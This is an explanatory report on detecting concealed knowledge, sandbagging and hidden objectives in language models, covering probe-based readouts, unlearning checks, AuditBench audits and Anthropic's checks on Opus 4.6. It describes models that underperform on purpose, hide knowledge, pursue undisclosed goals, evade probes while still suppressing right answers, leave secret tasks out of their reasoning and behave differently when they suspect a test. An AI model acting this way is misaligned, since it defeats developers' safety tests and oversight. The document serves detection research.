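The models in the image experiments weren't trained to give wrong answers, but a model can be trained to answer wrongly while still retaining the right answer. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test sandbagging. It matters because developers use tests to decide whether a model knows enough about subjects such as dangerous biology to need extra safeguards. A model that hides an answer fails such a test just as one that never learned it would.

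Researchers train models to conceal things the models have already shown they know. Since the researchers know what each model is hiding, they can check whether a detection method finds it.

### Wrong answers for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built an early collection of such models by fine-tuning eight open models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions. The training examples had correct answers when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In the addition set, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so "23 + 45 = 78" counts as true and "23 + 45 = 68" as false.

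The researchers trained probes on Alice's questions and applied them to Bob's. They scored each probe by how much of the gap between Bob's answers and Alice's it closed:

gap recovered = (probe − Bob) / (Alice − Bob)

Each term is an AUROC for separating true from false. The best method recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, the researchers trained the probe only on Alice's easiest questions and applied it to Bob's hardest. The best method recovered 75% of the gap between the average AUROCs for Bob (0.53) and Alice (0.87), which puts the probe's AUROC at about 0.79.

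The models may have used the right answer in some sets but not in others. To recognise 78 as Bob's answer, a model has to work out something close to the true sum, so it probably used the true sum to reach Bob's wrong one. Another set asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob's rule there only checks for words such as "not" and "never". A model could follow that rule without judging the sentences at all. The probe still recovered 86% of the gap in the harder test, so the model may have registered the right answer without using it.

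Training also pushed these models to retain the truth, because they had to answer correctly for Alice. A model trained only on errors might not retain it as well.

### A test for recognition

The concealed information test, which the psychologist David Lykken described in 1959, looks for recognition instead of lying. An investigator picks a detail that only the culprit would know, such as what a thief took, and presents it among plausible decoys while measuring the suspect's bodily responses. An innocent person has no reason to react more to the true item, so with five items they will react most to it a fifth of the time by chance. The chance of this happening on four such questions in a row is 1 in 625.

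Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapts the test to multiple-choice questions. The method records the model's internal vector x at the last token of each option. It then takes questions that the model answered correctly when nothing in the prompt pushed it to conceal, and computes

w = average of (x for the right option − mean x of the wrong options)

On a new question, the method scores each option as x · w and takes the highest-scoring one as the answer the model recognises. For example, a model that hides its knowledge of capitals might answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. If the scores are 1 for Sydney, 4 for Canberra and 0 for Melbourne and Perth, the method reports Canberra.

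Dingeto calls the method reference-free because it uses the decoys for comparison instead of a separately trained honest model. It does need some questions with known answers to compute w, but ten were enough for 82% accuracy on Gemma 2 9B.

Using several decoys also prevents a probe from finding the right answer by elimination. With only two options, a probe can detect which wrong answer the model is about to give and choose the other. One such probe scored 0.985 on a two-option task but fell to chance when Dingeto trained it on honest answers and tested it on concealed ones. The decoy-based method passed the same test.

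### How often it reads the hidden answer

The table shows how often the method picked the right answer when the model hid it and when the model didn't know it. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Form of concealment | Hidden answers read | Unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to deceive, eight models | 70–87% | 28–40% |
| Gemma 2 9B trained to sandbag | 85% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B trained to imitate a weaker model | 63% | 34% |
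| Password-locked Gemma 2 9B | 93% | about 30% |
| Circuit-broken Gemma 2 9B | 90% | about 30% |

The eight models came from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, and the method misread between 13% and 30% of their hidden answers. Other researchers built the last two models in the table. The password-locked model shows its ability only when the prompt contains a password, and circuit-breaking is a safety training method that disrupts a model's processing of harmful requests. The high scores on these two models make it less likely that the method works only because of something peculiar to Dingeto's own training.

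The trained models are also a better test than the instruction to deceive. A language model processes text from left to right, so an instruction that came after the options couldn't change the vectors recorded at the options, and the readout would automatically match the honest run. Training a model to conceal changes its weights, which can affect the vectors at every token.

Dingeto's method could also test whether the vector at "helium" marks that answer as correct when the user insists on hydrogen, which the sycophancy experiments did not check.

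Accuracy depends on which layer is read. When Gemma 2 9B was instructed to deceive, accuracy rose to 85% at layer 24 and fell back towards the level for unknown questions in the late layers, so someone who read only the last layers would have found almost no evidence of what the model knew.

### Telling hiding from erasure

Developers sometimes try to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, a process called unlearning. They then need to know whether the knowledge is gone or the model has only stopped expressing it. If the method finds no recognised answer, the model may have lost the knowledge or never had it. Applying the method to the base checkpoint, the copy saved before unlearning, distinguishes these possibilities.

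Dingeto used an unlearning method called RMU, which scrambles a model's internal representations of the chosen subject. In Gemma 2 9B, the share of answers the detection method could read fell from 85% in the base checkpoint to 39%, about the same as the 35% for unknown questions. In a version of Qwen2.5-7B that other researchers had trained with RMU, the share fell from 85% to 36% on biology. A second unlearning method, NPO, left a larger share readable in zephyr-7b-beta, where it fell from 91% to 51%.

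The removal was not very precise. When Dingeto applied unlearning only to cybersecurity, readings also fell from 91% to 68% on biology and from 76% to 51% on chemistry.

Dingeto uses "erased" in a limited sense, for knowledge that no prompt, password or trigger brings back while the weights stay fixed. Other researchers have used a little further training to recover much of what unlearning seemed to remove. RMU also disrupts the kind of internal state that the readout depends on. A blank reading is therefore good evidence that the model no longer registers the answer while it runs, but weaker evidence that its weights have lost the fact.

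The base checkpoint also makes it possible to flag single answers without an answer key. Dingeto computes w from the base checkpoint's honest answers, applies it to the altered model, and calculates

D = highest option score − score of the option the model chose

In the Canberra example, D is 4 − 1 = 3. If the model recognises none of the options, their scores should be close together and D should be small. The table gives the AUROC for telling hidden answers from unknown ones, alongside the AUROC of a detector that uses only the model's outputs.

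| Model | Internal detector | Outputs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to sandbag | 0.718 | 0.645 | (not reported) |
| Password-locked | 0.892 | 0.845 | 0.929 |
| Circuit-broken | 0.848 | 0.860 | 0.899 |

For the sandbagging model, the internal detector would misrank a random pair about 28% of the time, which is too often to accuse a model over a single answer. The other two models answered with low confidence when they were hiding something, so their outputs revealed a lot. In a separate test on Gemma 2 9B, Dingeto compared deceptive answers with honest ones. As the deceptive answers became more confident, the output detector's AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while the internal detector's stayed near 0.95. Internal access therefore seems most useful against confident concealment, although this result comes from one model.

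### Whether recognition affects the answer

Dingeto tested whether w influences answers by taking questions that Gemma 2 9B could answer and adding w to the vectors at a wrong option's tokens. The model then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for 150 random directions. In Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the rate was 12.2%.

A matched control used the same tokens but added a direction that promotes the option's letter as an output. This never changed the answer. Dingeto concludes that w acts upstream of the output and does something the output direction does not. But an output direction normally matters at the final position, where the model is about to write its answer, so its lack of effect at the option's tokens isn't surprising. Adding it at the final position would show whether it can change the answer at all. The comparison with random directions is better evidence.

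The steering shows that recognition can influence the choice, but neither the steering nor an ablation established that the model depends on this direction. A more informative experiment would remove the direction while the model is hiding an answer. If the model then gave the right answer more often, it had probably been using recognition to avoid that answer, which would be suppression.

Dingeto trained another version of Gemma 2 9B to evade the readout, which then recovered only 34% of the model's hidden answers, against 31% for questions it didn't know. Stronger probes found nothing either. Yet when concealing, the model chose the right option only 11% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. To score that low, a model must use some information about the right answer to avoid it, so this one registered the evidence and suppressed it even though no probe detected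 it.

The method can't rule out hidden knowledge in a model that may have learned to evade it. It also needs a list of candidate answers. Dingeto extended it to open questions by sampling candidates from the model, but on those questions it identified 74% of a sandbagging model's hidden answers, compared with 68% for a classifier given only the text. Outside auditors also often lack the base checkpoint that the detector needs.

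### Searching for an unknown objective

Someone auditing a model for a hidden objective, a goal it pursues but doesn't disclose, doesn't know which goal to test for, unlike a police investigator who already knows what the thief took. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools for this more open search.

Researchers trained each of several versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from invented documents describing it. The researchers then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

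| Tools available to the auditor | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of a reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The second technique, which Marks and colleagues introduced in 2025, resembles the one Anthropic used when it had Opus 4.6 write the next user message after the model misreported 491. The helper model wrote many varied prompts for each technique. Without the helper model, the three techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

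Tools that read or changed the model's internal state contributed less. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. Activation oracles and one form of steering helped most. On models that learned from conversations, internal tools made almost no difference overall. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders added little for any group.

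These figures depend on the auditor as well as the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce relevant evidence and still not help, because the auditor didn't use the tool enough, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into a hypothesis. A more capable auditor than Haiku 4.5 might get more from the same readings. Counting any correct guess among ten also overstates how useful every tool is, since a real auditor would still have to work out which guess was right.

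Not all the planted behaviours are objectives. A model trained on examples of flattery may have learned only a habit, which the auditor could usually spot in ordinary replies. A secret loyalty is closer to an objective, but biased answers about a country don't show that the model represents a goal and shapes its answers to serve it.

Before they were trained not to confess, the models often described their behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were aware of it. But a model trained on documents about its own behaviour might just be recalling them. Confessions from models trained only on example conversations would be better evidence that a model can register its own tendencies.

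### Checking Claude Opus 4.6 for sandbagging

Anthropic checked Opus 4.6 for sandbagging without a planted secret to look for, starting with the model's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, and researchers reviewed the suspicious ones but found no explicit sandbagging. Anthropic also looked for tasks on which scores had clearly fallen during training, and found eight among about 200. Refusals explained three of them. Anthropic had no clear explanation for two others, both related to weapons of mass destruction, but suspected harmless variation.

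Anthropic acknowledges that subtle, unspoken sandbagging could easily escape these checks. It thinks consistent sandbagging is unlikely because the model would sometimes state its intention. Another result in the same system card weakens this argument. When testers told models to carry out a harmful side task in secret, Opus 4.6 mentioned the task in its reasoning 26% of the time, compared with 74% for Opus 4.5. This shows that a model's reasoning can leave out a task it is working on, although the model might behave differently when it hasn't been told to keep the task secret.

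The company then built directions for awareness of being tested from pairs of prompts, one indicating a test and the other not. It also used directions associated with refusal. Researchers weakened each direction in turn while the model answered questions from two tasks in the biology benchmark LAB-Bench, one on laboratory protocols and the other on molecular cloning. Accuracy didn't change significantly on either task.

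If the model had been sharply lowering its scores whenever those directions signalled a test, weakening the directions should have raised the scores. The result makes such a large reduction less likely on the two biology tasks, but it doesn't rule out a small one, or sandbagging triggered by another signal. It also doesn't cover the tests Anthropic uses to decide on safeguards for dangerous capabilities, because LAB-Bench isn't one of them.

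The method did change behaviour elsewhere. In automated audits, weakening one of the testing directions made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful system prompts, while weakening random directions had much smaller effects. This makes it less likely that the biology result came from an ineffective intervention. The company could test the method more directly on a model known to sandbag, such as a password-locked one. If weakening the same kind of direction didn't recover that model's hidden ability, a null result for Opus 4.6 would be weak evidence against sandbagging.

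### Awareness of being tested that the model doesn't mention

Weakening the testing direction also made Opus 4.6 much less likely to write that it might be in a test. To see whether the awareness itself had gone, Anthropic used an activation oracle, which describes internal vectors in words, on transcripts from a contrived scenario that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail. The researchers applied the oracle to 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the model as aware if any description suggested that the model was reasoning about being evaluated.

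The rate of unspoken awareness was very high by default. Weakening the direction almost eliminated written mentions, but unspoken awareness, though substantially reduced, remained fairly high. A transcript that never mentions a test is therefore poor evidence that the model hasn't registered one. This also limits the biology result, because the model may still have registered that it was answering test questions even with the direction weakened.

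The exact rate is less reliable because one description in 50 was enough. If the oracle wrongly mentioned a test at 2% of tokens, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag 64% of transcripts from a model with no such awareness:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

Applying the same rule to ordinary conversations would show how often this happens. The rate probably isn't typical of other tests either, because Anthropic chose the blackmail scenario partly for being unrealistic.

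A model may also be aware that it is being tested without this affecting its behaviour. In the blackmail test, misbehaviour stayed near zero with or without the intervention, so there's no sign that awareness was restraining the model. But in the automated audits, weakening the testing direction increased misbehaviour. Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested, in which case audits underestimate how often it would help with real misuse. Or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also suspect a test when it received a real request. Comparing the signal's strength in real misuse attempts and in matched tests could help distinguish these explanations.

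### Would unplanned concealment look the same?

The main objection to these experiments is that researchers usually add concealment to a finished model through brief extra training. If concealment arose on its own over a long training run, it might take a different form inside the model, and a method that detects concealment added this way might miss it.

*AuditBench* gives this objection some support. With the weaker training against confession, the most successful technique exposed 86.6% of the behaviours that models had learned from documents. Its gains were modest for models that had learned from conversations, and largely disappeared after stronger training against confession. If the results depend this much on which artificial method researchers used, there is little reason to expect unplanned concealment to match any one method.

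A detector can also learn to recognise the extra training instead of the concealment. *Seamless Deception* (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish short stories written by concealing models from stories written by the original models. Only the concealing models had been through the extra training, so models fine-tuned for some harmless purpose would be a useful control. According to the paper's title, larger models are better at concealing knowledge, so success on small models may not carry over to large ones.

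Models that already censor certain subjects are a more natural test because they weren't built for an experiment. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that using next-token completion instead of ordinary chat raised DeepSeek-R1's honesty score from 15.3 to 82.6 and Qwen3.5-397B's from 27.1 to 75.6. A similar technique, continuing plain text, had the highest success rate in *AuditBench*, where the behaviours were planted, so at least one finding from planted behaviours seems to hold for models that weren't built for experiments.

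This answers only part of the objection. Censorship is still something developers train into a model, and it may mostly affect how the model replies as a chat assistant, which would explain why leaving the chat format helps. A goal that emerged during reinforcement learning might influence the model in any format. If a method misses planted concealment, there is good reason to distrust it, but success on such tests gives much less reason to trust it on a production model.

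In March, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risk from Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It also suspected that some problematic behaviours remained undetected, and recommended investigating the model's awareness of being tested more deeply.

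The doubt has continued with later models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, mainly covers newer models, including Claude Mythos 5. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but acknowledges that those capabilities, and the models' awareness of being tested, may be greater than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

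Their review was relatively brief and relied only on the internal version of the report, so they couldn't check the underlying evidence. Anthropic could address part of their doubt by planting concealed misbehaviour in models comparable to its newest ones, running its full assessment without telling the assessors which models were altered, and publishing how many the assessors caught.
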